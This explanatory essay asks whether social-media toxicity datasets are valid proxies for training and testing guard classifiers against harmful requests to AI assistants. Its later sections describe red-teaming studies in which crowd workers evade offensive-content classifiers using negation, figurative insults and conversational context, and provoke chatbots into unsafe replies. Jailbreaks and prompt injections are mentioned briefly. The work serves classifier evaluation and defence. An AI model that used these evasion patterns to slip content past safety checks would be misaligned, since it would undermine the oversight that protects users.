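# Whether Social Media Toxicity Datasets Are Valid Proxies for Harmful Requests to AI Assistants

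## Comment moderation, assistant guards and how both are scored

A social media toxicity dataset is a collection of comments that people wrote to or about one another online, each labeled by whether human readers found it toxic. Researchers made these datasets to train classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for moderating discussion pages. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) repeats the usual definition of toxic language as language that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

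AI assistants such as ChatGPT created a need for a different classifier, because providers want to catch harmful requests. These are messages that ask for content or help that would cause harm or break the provider's policy. A guard is a classifier that labels messages to an assistant, or the assistant's replies, as safe or unsafe. Early builders of guards had plenty of labelled comments but very few labelled requests, so they often used the comments. But a harmful request can be polite, so a classifier that is good at spotting rudeness may not be good at spotting harmful requests.

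### How people make a toxicity dataset

The best-known example comes from the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and each other's conduct. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 63 million comments posted there between 2004 and 2015. They took the comments from the revision history, which records every edit, because editors tend to delete personal attacks quickly and a snapshot of the current pages would miss many of them. They filtered out messages from bots and administrative templates.

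Nobody can label 63 million comments by hand, so researchers have to choose a subset. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks, which gives a classifier little to learn from. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, bringing the share in the combined set to 11.7%. This is a sensible way to collect examples, but it makes attacks more than ten times as common in the dataset as on Wikipedia.

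Wulczyn and colleagues asked paid online crowd workers whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten of them judged each comment. If a majority saw an attack, the comment was labeled "attack".

Those labels cover personal attacks only. Crowd workers also judged comments from the same source for toxicity, and *Wikipedia Talk Labels* is a public release of their judgments on more than 100,000 comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then ran the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition on Wikipedia comments whose data became a standard resource. The copy distributed with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Each comment has yes-or-no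 labels, decided by majority vote, for toxicity and five subtypes (severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks). Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, counted 21,384 toxic comments (9.6%) in the whole set. The licence lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose.

Civil Comments, a later and much larger collection, contains nearly two million comments from about fifty English-language news sites. Its raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue (2026) points out in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that they saw each comment alone, without the comment it answered.

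A majority vote gives a comment that six out of ten readers call an attack the same label as one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues found that their classifiers improved when trained instead on the share of annotators who called a comment an attack, even at predicting the majority label. Their annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

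Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had students relabel 1,983 of the Jigsaw comments and found agreement of 0.57. The new labels broadly matched the old ones. The researchers had deliberately left out the most severe comments, so agreement on the full set may well be higher. They also read 60 comments on which five annotators had split three to two, and judged that 46 of the splits involved something subjective, mostly whether a borderline remark was an insult at all. Labels also depend on who the annotators are. Goyal and colleagues found statistically significant differences between how African American and LGBTQ raters labelled comments about identity and how other raters did. Some apparent classifier error on these datasets is therefore disagreement between readers.

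Discussion sites often use a classifier together with human moderators. The classifier scores incoming comments, and the moderators review as many of the flagged ones as they have time for. Kivlichan and colleagues found that moderators use their time more effectively when they review the comments with the most uncertain classifications rather than those with the highest toxicity scores.

### What a guard does and where it sits

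An assistant has to answer within seconds, which leaves little time for human review, so the software around it has to act on its own. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "guardrail" for an algorithm that takes in a language model's inputs and outputs, then decides whether and how to intervene. The guard is the classifier that this decision can be based on.

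A guard can run at two points. It can read a user's message before the assistant's model does, and the system can refuse immediately if the guard labels the message "unsafe". If the message passes, the model writes a reply, and the guard can read the reply together with the message before the user sees anything. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) calls these two jobs prompt moderation and response moderation.

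A user's request and an assistant's reply can differ in whether they are harmful. In *Llama Guard*, which introduced a guard from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that harmfully suggests stealing one from a zoo. They complained that none of the comment-moderation tools then available treated judging requests and judging replies as separate tasks, although users mostly ask for help and assistants mostly provide it. Comments on a talk page have no such division of roles.

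Most recent guards are language models trained to produce the word "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes followed by the category of harm. The probability of that word serves as a score. Researchers also use guards as judges, for example to count how many attacks on a new model succeeded, so a guard that works badly on requests can distort their measurements.

### Why early builders used comments

Comments were useful to anyone building a guard from scratch because they were public, they numbered in the hundreds of thousands, and someone else had already paid to label them. Inan and colleagues list datasets from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They call reusing existing moderation tools "a reasonable starting point", then explain why they built something else. One of those tools was Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, which will shut down at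 the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Messages to assistants, by contrast, mostly stayed with the companies that received them. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, trained OpenAI's moderation classifier partly on production traffic, after masking personal information. The dataset they released contained none of that traffic. It consisted of text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and text generated by a model. In 2022, an outsider would have struggled to find a large labelled sample of real requests to assistants.

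### Precision, recall and the rest

The same handful of measures serves for comment classifiers and for guards. Suppose 1,000 messages reach an assistant and 50 of them are harmful. The share of all messages that are harmful is the base rate, here 5%. An invented guard produces these results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
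| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 40 out of 70, or 0.57. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96%, only one percentage point higher than the 95% that a guard would get by never flagging anything.

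A guard normally bases each verdict on a score between 0 and 1, and flags the message if the score is above a threshold the builder picks. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose the builder raises it until the guard flags only 30 messages, 27 of them harmful. Precision rises to 0.90, recall falls to 0.54, and F1 is 0.68, almost exactly what it was before. Users would immediately notice a difference between the two guards that the F1 scores don't show.

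The right threshold depends on what the classifier is used for. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to estimate how common attacks were across Wikipedia, so they chose the threshold at which false alarms and misses cancel out, 0.425. Precision and recall were both 0.63 at that threshold. A company worried about requests for weapons instructions might accept many more false alarms, and a company whose customers complain about refusals might accept fewer.

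AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the need to choose a single threshold. The evaluator plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect classifier gets 1. One that scores messages at random gets roughly the share of messages that are harmful, so an AUPRC of 0.60 is respectable when 5% of messages are harmful and poor when half are. Inan and colleagues preferred AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps a user choose a threshold later. AUPRC requires a score for every message, so they used precision, recall and F1 for the two systems in their comparison that gave no probabilities. Lek and colleagues were still reporting F1 and AUPRC in September 2026.

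Some papers report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. AUROC can make a classifier look better than it is when harmful items are rare. At the threshold Wulczyn and colleagues used, the false-positive rate was only 0.34%, yet more than a third of the flagged comments were not attacks, because harmless comments far outnumbered attacks.

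The base rate causes the same problem when a guard moves from a test set to real traffic, the messages that users send to a working assistant. The guard in the table catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags about 3.2% of harmless ones. If those rates stayed the same everywhere, its precision would be 0.96 on a test set that is half harmful. But Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. In 10,000 prompts at that base rate, the guard would catch about three of the four self-harm prompts and raise about 316 false alarms, giving a precision of about 0.01. A precision or F1 figure from a test set is therefore of little use for predicting the same figure in deployment unless one knows the base rate in both places. The guard's catch and false-alarm rates would probably change too, because real messages differ from those in the test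 set.

### The question, in two forms

A proxy is something that people measure or use in place of the thing they care about, usually because it is easier to get. The question here is whether labelled comments are a good enough proxy for harmful requests to an AI assistant. People often conflate two forms of this question, one about evaluating models and the other about training them. Both uses appear in a dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The card is for a set built from the Jigsaw comments for evaluating models, and it includes a pointer to the original dataset for readers who want to train one.

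Comments are a valid proxy for training if a guard trained on them catches harmful requests about as well as a guard trained on requests. The natural measure is the transfer gap, the difference in score between a classifier trained on other data and one trained on data like the test data. If a guard trained on comments gets an F1 of 0.50 on messages to an assistant, and the same model trained on such messages gets 0.75, the transfer gap is 0.25. The gap isolates the effect of the training data only if everything else stays the same, which is often not the case in published comparisons. Gaps can also occur between one set of comments and another. Kivlichan and colleagues built a benchmark in which classifiers are trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on news comments, which cover different topics, come from later years and have a base rate of 2.5% instead of 9.6%.

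How good a proxy dataset needs to be depends on what other data the builder has. Markov and colleagues found public data useful as a "noisy cold start", a rough first training set, but they warn that adding academic datasets once there are enough properly labelled examples may make the classifier worse.

When comments are used to test a guard, they have predictive validity if the guard's score on them predicts its performance on real traffic. This validity can be partial. If guard A beats guard B on both comments and real traffic, the comments were good enough to choose between them, even if both guards score a third lower on traffic. The comment scores would still not justify promising a particular rate of false alarms.

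The second form seems to me the more serious one to get wrong.

A model trained on poor data will score low on a sound test set, but a poor test set hides the problem, so the builder learns of it from users instead.

Yue's experiments include a small example of how a test on comments can mislead. Yue had language models label comments for toxicity and found that they wrongly flagged more comments when the word "you" appeared. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the non-toxic news comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those that contained four or more, while a single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku showed the same bias on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in dialogues between people and a chatbot. Those dialogues came from a research dataset, not real traffic, and this is one fault in one model. Still, a developer who had estimated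 Haiku's false alarms from comments would have found a serious defect and spent time fixing it, with no evidence that it would have affected chatbot users.

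## What toxicity labels and harmful-request labels measure

Haiku's trouble with the word "you" is a fault in one model, which its developer could fix. A more general reason to doubt social media comments as a proxy for harmful requests is that their labels may measure the wrong property. Psychologists call the property a test is meant to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test's score measures it. Toxicity and the harmfulness of a request are different constructs. If they differ enough, a classifier could reproduce every label in a comment dataset and still be poor at detecting harmful requests.

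### The definition of toxicity, taken apart

The usual definition of toxicity covers both a comment's manner, such as rudeness, and its likely effect, which is making someone leave the discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses the same definition and adds that the service scores a phrase by its "perceived impact" on a conversation.

Some editors who read a toxic comment on a talk page leave, and the encyclopedia loses their work. In a conversation with an assistant, the user who wrote the message is usually the only person present, so there is nobody else to drive away.

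The part about manner applies somewhat better, since people do swear at machines and a rater can recognise it. But a message can only be disrespectful if there is someone to disrespect. Sometimes the target is a person, such as a neighbour the user wants to mock, and a guard should take that into account. Often the only target is the software. "Unreasonable" here describes how someone behaves in a discussion. It doesn't fit a calm question about door locks well, even if the user wants help with a burglary, which is unreasonable in the ordinary sense.

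*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) argues that no text is toxic by itself, and that toxicity arises when an audience perceives a message as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. In the paper's example, someone sends a vile insult in Chinese to a person who can't read Chinese. The message has low toxicity in that exchange because nobody feels anything, but it would become toxic if it reached a reader who understood it. By the same reasoning, an insult that a user types to an assistant and no person ever reads would have almost no toxicity. This position is philosophical, with no experiment behind it, and would make toxicity very hard to label, but it shows how much the ordinary idea of toxicity depends on a human audience.

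The claim that toxicity makes people leave is doubtful even for comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, so toxic posts seem to have kept some readers engaged. The paper also points out that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to meet both parts, while the instructions to raters let them call a comment toxic if it meets either one.

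That mismatch makes Perspective a worse measure of toxicity, but it slightly strengthens the case for reusing the labels. If raters often went by rudeness alone, the labels never depended much on whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. They therefore lose little when applied to requests to an AI assistant, where there is no other participant to drive away. But they would then mostly record rudeness, which isn't what a provider wants to stop.

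Some researchers have applied the definition to language models anyway. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines toxicity in a language model in almost the same words, including the part about leaving a discussion. The researchers then used Perspective to score models' replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The definition can be applied to a reply, because a person reads it and could leave the conversation. But a user who asks how to break into a house and gets a courteous, well-organised answer has no reason to leave, so the definition misses this kind of harmful reply.

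### Harm in the words and harm in the help

An insult harms people when the target or a bystander reads it. This is called expressive harm because it comes from the words themselves, and a moderator can prevent most of it by deleting them in time. Reading a request for a forged invoice hurts nobody, but harm follows if the assistant supplies the invoice and the user sends it to a company that pays it. This is called instrumental harm because the request is a way to get something the user can then use to do harm.

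Raters can judge whether a comment is toxic by considering how a reader would react to it, but to judge whether a request is harmful, they have to consider what a good answer would let the user do. That may take some knowledge of fraud, chemistry or computer security.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of how to train safety classifiers, puts the two kinds of harm in one category. Under its working definition, a prompt is harmful if it attempts to extract private information, generate misleading content, create hateful, violent or sexual content, or enable crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks. Comment datasets have labels that roughly correspond to the hateful, violent and sexual content, but little for the rest. Even where the labels correspond, the definition is about what the user wants to create, so a request for a hateful poem can be harmful even if it contains no hateful language.

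Guards built for assistants also miss some harmful prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces one such guard and analyzes the harmful prompts it missed. Some asked for persuasive misinformation framed as an ordinary writing task. Others used indirect phrasing with no obviously harmful keyword, and a few made sense only with earlier messages that the guard hadn't received. Training on requests doesn't eliminate these misses, so a comment classifier that misses such prompts should be compared with a guard that also misses some of them.

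The safety of an exchange also depends on how the model responds. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who politely asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. Given the same request, one model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another begins to list the steps.

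To measure how much this matters, they put 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and had another language model judge whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. In the original sources, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. The label on the prompt matched the label on the reply in 50.46% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.06.

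These figures overstate the gap between harmful requests and harmful replies. According to the study's breakdown of sources, about five in six of the "malicious" prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which are texts meant to override an assistant's instructions and needn't ask for anything dangerous. A request is also still harmful if the model refuses it. A more informative result is that 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. The harm a request leads to therefore depends heavily on which model receives it, whereas a comment on a talk page can do harm without a reply.

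### Tone against harm

Tone and harm can vary separately, which gives four kinds of message. The examples are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | "You useless bot, write something that makes that fat idiot Dana quit the choir." | "This stupid spreadsheet is broken again. Fix the damn formula." |
| Polite | "Could you please help me write a letter that gets my grandmother to tell me her PIN?" | "Could you suggest a name for my sister's cat?" |

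A perfect rudeness detector would flag the top row of the table, while a perfect detector of harmful requests would flag the left-hand column. They would give the same result for the examples about Dana and the cat, but different results for those about the spreadsheet and the grandmother.

The effect of this disagreement depends on how many messages fall into each cell. Let $r$ be the share of harmful messages that are rude, and $s$ the share of harmless messages that are rude. A perfect rudeness detector used as a guard against harmful messages has a recall of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $s$. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful and 10 of those are rude, while 40 of the 950 harmless ones are rude. The detector flags 50 messages, 10 of which are harmful, so its precision and recall are both 0.20.

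The detector guards poorly against harmful messages, but it is better than guessing, because one in five of the messages it flags is harmful, compared with one in twenty overall. Rudeness carries some information about harm whenever $r$ is larger than $s$. If 40 of the 50 harmful messages had been rude, the same detector would have had a recall of 0.80.

How well comments work as a proxy depends partly on how rudely users ask assistants for harmful things, which nobody can learn from a collection of comments. Rudeness probably varies a lot by type of harm, because users who want help harassing someone are often angry at that person, while those who want help with a fraud have no particular reason to swear.

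Real comment classifiers also respond to subject matter, because words about killing or sex are more common in toxic comments. They may therefore catch some polite but harmful requests by topic, and may also flag a harmless question about a murder mystery.

### Harmful text in a harmless task

The table leaves out messages in which the user's instruction and the accompanying text would get different labels. A user might paste in a page of extremist propaganda and write, "Please translate this." The instruction is polite and harmless, but the page may be toxic and dangerous.

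In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such content. They had a language model without safety training write 2,500 answers to harmful questions in ten categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API classed as harmful. Two people checked 400 of these and agreed that all were harmful.

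The researchers then combined every text with each of nine ordinary tasks. Some tasks, such as translating or summarising, mostly rework the user's text. Others, such as writing posts on the same topic about a fictional ethnic group, draw more on what the model already knows. Nine models each produced 12,213 replies, and the Moderation API labelled those too.

Translation led to a harmful reply in 51.2% of cases on average, summarising in 40.0%, and the posts about the fictional group in only 7.1%. Averaged over all nine tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful replies 4.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 35.5%. Texts with graphic violence led to an average of 4.8 harmful replies across the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts.

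Chu and colleagues treat a harmful reply as a failure and cite a code of ethics under which professional translators must refuse material that could harm the public interest. It's not obvious that this rule should apply to every user. A content moderator who can't read a threatening post has a good reason to want it translated, and the study didn't vary who was asking or why. The study also used the same API to choose the texts and grade the replies, so an accurate translation of a flagged text would tend to be flagged too. The 51.2% probably measures how often models followed instructions more than how often they did harm.

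The study shows that the label on a message containing an instruction and pasted text depends on whether the rater judges the instruction, the pasted text or the likely use of the result, which matters when choosing test data. Raters of social media comments judge only the text. A classifier trained on their labels might well catch a hateful page pasted into a request, and could do this better than a guard that concentrates on the instruction. But it would have no basis for telling whether the user was a moderator or a propagandist.

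Chu and colleagues found that mixing harmful text into longer harmless text lowered the detection rate of four external safeguards by at least 0.25. A test on comments would probably not reveal this weakness, because most comments are far shorter than the documents people paste into assistants.

### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, and they divide the question of construct validity into several smaller ones. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the distinctions between them to computer systems. Four of these distinctions are useful here.

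Content validity is how fully a test covers the construct it is meant to measure. A maths exam without geometry lacks it. A test of guards would need examples of every kind of request the provider wants to stop, in roughly the forms users send. None of the six Jigsaw labels fits the letter to the grandmother.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) separates disputes about whether a definition captures the right concept from disputes about whether a test follows its definition. Most efforts to improve comment datasets, such as recruiting more raters or writing clearer instructions, aim to make the labels follow the definition more closely. They can't help much if toxicity is the wrong concept for identifying harmful requests to AI assistants.

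A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. If comment labels are a good proxy for harmful requests, classifiers trained on them should mostly flag the same messages as classifiers made for assistants. *WildChat* (2024), which released a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, allows a rough check because it reports results from both OpenAI's Moderation API and Detoxify, an open classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

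From those figures, Detoxify flagged about 62% of the messages that Moderation flagged, compared with 8% of all messages, so the two classifiers clearly respond to some of the same things. But Moderation passed more than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged. *ShareChat* (2025) repeated the comparison on newer conversations with several chatbots and again found substantial differences. Both studies counted a message as toxic if its Detoxify score was above 0.1, a very low threshold that would produce many extra flags. Neither classifier's labels are ground truth, so we can't tell from the disagreement which one was wrong.

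Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a score shouldn't depend on things it isn't supposed to measure. A guard's score should stay about the same when a user adds a swear word to a question about spreadsheets. The natural test is to write each request twice, once politely and once rudely, and compare the scores. Yue's finding about the word "you" shows a failure of this kind, since the word has little to do with whether a comment is toxic.

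Predictive validity matters most to someone choosing a guard. To test it, a researcher would score several guards on comments and on a labelled random sample of real traffic, then see whether the comment scores predicted the traffic scores. This is expensive because harmful messages are rare, so the sample has to be large to contain enough of them. Outsiders also usually can't get the traffic.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. Those working in industry said their own evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), not on published benchmarks. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent an industry, but their preference makes sense if they need predictive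 validity.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Many language model benchmarks have validity problems like those of comment datasets. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, citing "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. More than a quarter relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. Testing a guard on Wikipedia comments because they are free to download is a clear example of convenience sampling.

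Safety benchmarks seem to have even weaker definitions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

Yu and colleagues also describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem. A benchmark's designers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the responses into a number. Each step can lose part of the original idea, and the number has no known relation to harm. In their example, a toxicity score falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, but nobody has shown that users come to half as much harm.

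Testing a guard on social media comments adds a third proxy to the two that tests on prompts already use. A provider ultimately cares about harm to people, but it can't observe most of that harm, so it writes a policy that forbids certain requests. Raters can't read everyone's conversations, so they apply the policy to test prompts. Labelled prompts are scarce, so the evaluator replaces them with comments. Each substitution may be reasonable, but good performance on the comments is evidence about harm only if all three are valid.

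When a score is only weakly linked to the property it is meant to measure, optimising for the score weakens that link further. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that developers can improve a score while the property behind it remains uncertain, particularly once the score becomes a target. A team that tunes a guard to a comment dataset will make it better at matching the raters' judgements of those comments, whatever those judgements were based on.

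Benchmarks with similar aims can also disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the correlations were often weak. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests.

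According to Desai and colleagues, a weak correlation between two tests may mean that one of them is invalid, or that both are valid measures of different parts of a broad concept. The second reading is more favorable to comment datasets, which may measure one part of harmfulness well. Under either reading, that two tests are both called "safety" tests is no reason to expect the same guard to score best on both.

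### The case for comments

One argument for reusing social media comment data is that hate, harassment and sexual content also appear in requests to AI assistants, and may make up most of the harmful content a provider handles. In WildChat, sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that the Moderation API flagged. A provider with similar traffic could get most of its flags right with a classifier that was never trained on questions about fraud.

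Requests to write abuse also tend to contain abuse. Someone who wants a cruel post about Dana will often describe Dana's faults in roughly the language the post should use, or paste in a draft for the assistant to sharpen. Classifying an assistant's replies is also very similar to classifying social media posts, because a racist rant written by a model has much the same words and the same power to hurt as one posted by a person.

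Comments also have the advantage that real people wrote them, so they include slang, misspellings and half-finished thoughts. Many test prompts come from researchers or other models. Chu and colleagues, for instance, had a model generate their harmful texts and told it to write like a human.

The labels on requests aren't fully reliable either. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits *ToxicChat* (2023), a labelled set of real messages to a chatbot, and attributes some disagreements over its labels to borderline sexual content and harassment, where some providers' policies are stricter than others'. The GLiGuard researchers complain that annotators marked some test prompts as harmful for containing phrases like "wipe out the competition". One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed said that even psychiatrists had struggled to agree on what counts as harm in their field. A comment classifier that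 disagrees with such labels is therefore not always wrong.

These are good arguments for using comments to cover some harms, but weaker ones for using them to cover all harms. The 88.51% comes from a classifier, and the categories that Chu and colleagues took from the Moderation API don't include fraud or hacking. If the API had the same categories when the WildChat researchers used it, a polite request for a phishing email would normally have gone uncounted.

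The figure also counts every message equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. A provider might reasonably worry more about one useful answer on making a weapon than about a thousand explicit stories. The overlap in sexual content is weaker than it appears, because a user can ask for an explicit story in language that no reader of a news site would call toxic. The case for using comments as a proxy is much stronger for hate and harassment, where the request and the result often use the same words.

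### Three predictions

If the difference between what the two kinds of labels measure matters in practice, classifiers trained on comments should have low recall on polite requests for harmful help. The cleanest test would be to write a polite and a rude version of each request in a harmful set and compare how many of each a classifier catches. The test should include a guard model trained on requests for comparison, since some polite requests are hard for any classifier. The prediction fails if the comment classifier catches the polite versions about as often as the guard model does.

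Comment classifiers should also wrongly flag many harmless messages that are rude or that quote something rude. Their false-positive rate on these messages should be well above their rate on other harmless messages, and above the rate of a guard trained on requests on the same messages. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites earlier work in which comment classifiers flagged people who had only quoted a toxic remark, for example to say that they had deleted it. Users of assistants have many reasons to quote such remarks, such as asking whether a message from an ex-partner amounts to a threat or getting help reporting a colleague's slur.

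Finally, the transfer gap should be smaller for hate and sexual content than for help with wrongdoing such as fraud, hacking or weapons. To test this, researchers need to report results for each type of harm, because a single overall score mainly reflects which types the test set contains. If the gap were equally large for every type, the difference between toxicity and harmfulness would be a poor explanation for it, and another cause, such as the length or format of the messages, would be more likely.

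## Comment classifiers tested on conversations with chatbots, 2019 to 2021

Most chatbots of the late 2010s made small talk and could give little help to a user who wanted to commit a crime. Their developers worried mainly about offensive messages from users and offensive replies from the bots. Comment datasets are labeled for similar language, so a comment classifier used in a chatbot still had to detect offensive language, only in a new setting. This was an easier test than using the classifier to catch harmful requests.

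Developers had used online comments to help train chatbot filters by 2018. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a filter for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build social chatbots. The organisers trained a classifier on the Jigsaw comments, used it to pick offensive and inoffensive posts from internet forums, and trained the filter on those posts. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, reported an F1 of 0.955 for this approach on text outside the training domain, compared with 0.75 for models trained on public labelled datasets.

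### Three rounds of trying to fool a classifier

In a harder test, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, on the Jigsaw comments, merging all the toxic labels into one "offensive" class (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019). Its F1 score was 0.83 on comments held back for testing.

The researchers then asked crowd workers to fool the classifier by writing messages that it passed as safe but that the workers considered not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Each worker played for five points, with two tries at each. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them together with the comments and opened a second round. They repeated this process for a third. In both later rounds, a message had to get past the original classifier and the latest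 retrained one.

As a control, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to evade a classifier. Every new test set contained nine harmless lines of chat between strangers for each offensive message, about the same ratio as in the Wikipedia data. The table gives F1 on the offensive class.

| Test messages | Wikipedia comments only | Retrained after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Retrained on control messages |
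|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Control messages | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

A message entered a round only if those classifiers had missed it, so the zeros follow from the rules and don't measure how often the classifiers fail. The workers' scores are more useful for that. In the first round, workers averaged 4.56 points out of five, and 74% of their submissions got past the classifiers. By the third round, the average score had fallen to 1.6.

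The control messages are a fairer test of transfer because nobody chose them for being hard. The comment classifier scored 0.68 on them, and the same model with control messages added to its training scored 0.88, a transfer gap of 0.20. In the first batch of 100 offensive control messages set aside for testing, the comment classifier caught 59, which is well below the 82% it caught among Wikipedia comments but still useful.

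Some of the 0.20 may be an artefact. The harmless lines came from an existing set of friendly conversations, while paid workers wrote the offensive ones to order. A retrained classifier could score higher by learning to tell the two sources apart, which wouldn't help it classify what real users write.

Retraining also made the classifier flag more of the original Wikipedia comments overall, including more by mistake. After three rounds, its recall on them had risen from 0.82 to 0.86, but its precision had fallen from 0.85 to 0.71.

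### What got through

To see how the workers were getting past the classifier, Dinan and colleagues had people annotate 100 first-round messages and 100 control messages without knowing which were which. None of the first-round messages contained profanity, compared with 13 of the control messages. The first-round messages more often used negation (23 against 12), figurative language (19 against 11) or an insult that depended on knowledge of the world (14 against 8). One worker used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

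A fourth round added conversation by having workers read part of a friendly chat between two people and continue it with something offensive. Their average rose again, to 2.89 points, although they now faced the best retrained classifier. In one example, a person says they love to read and the other answers, "reading the menu doesnt count". No classifier could reliably detect the insult in that reply without the line before it.

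The researchers then trained new classifiers with and without the preceding conversation. Including it raised F1 on the fourth-round messages from 0.59 to 0.66 when the input marked where the conversation ended and the new message began, and by about half as much without that marking. A much simpler model that averages word meanings could not use the context, and its F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.24. Even though the fourth-round messages were written to exploit context, most of the stronger model's score came from the message itself.

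### Conversations with an actual bot

The 2019 experiment used only conversations between people. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Raters marked about 40% of the messages in the resulting 5,784 dialogues as offensive, and the bots had written a third of those.

A large classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and all the single messages from 2019 scored 0.85 on Wikipedia comments, 0.86 on the 2019 adversarial messages and only 0.61 on these dialogues. Adding bot dialogues to its training data raised its score on the dialogues to 0.81. A version given only one message at a time still scored 0.78, so most of the improvement came from training on the kinds of messages people write when they try to manipulate a bot.

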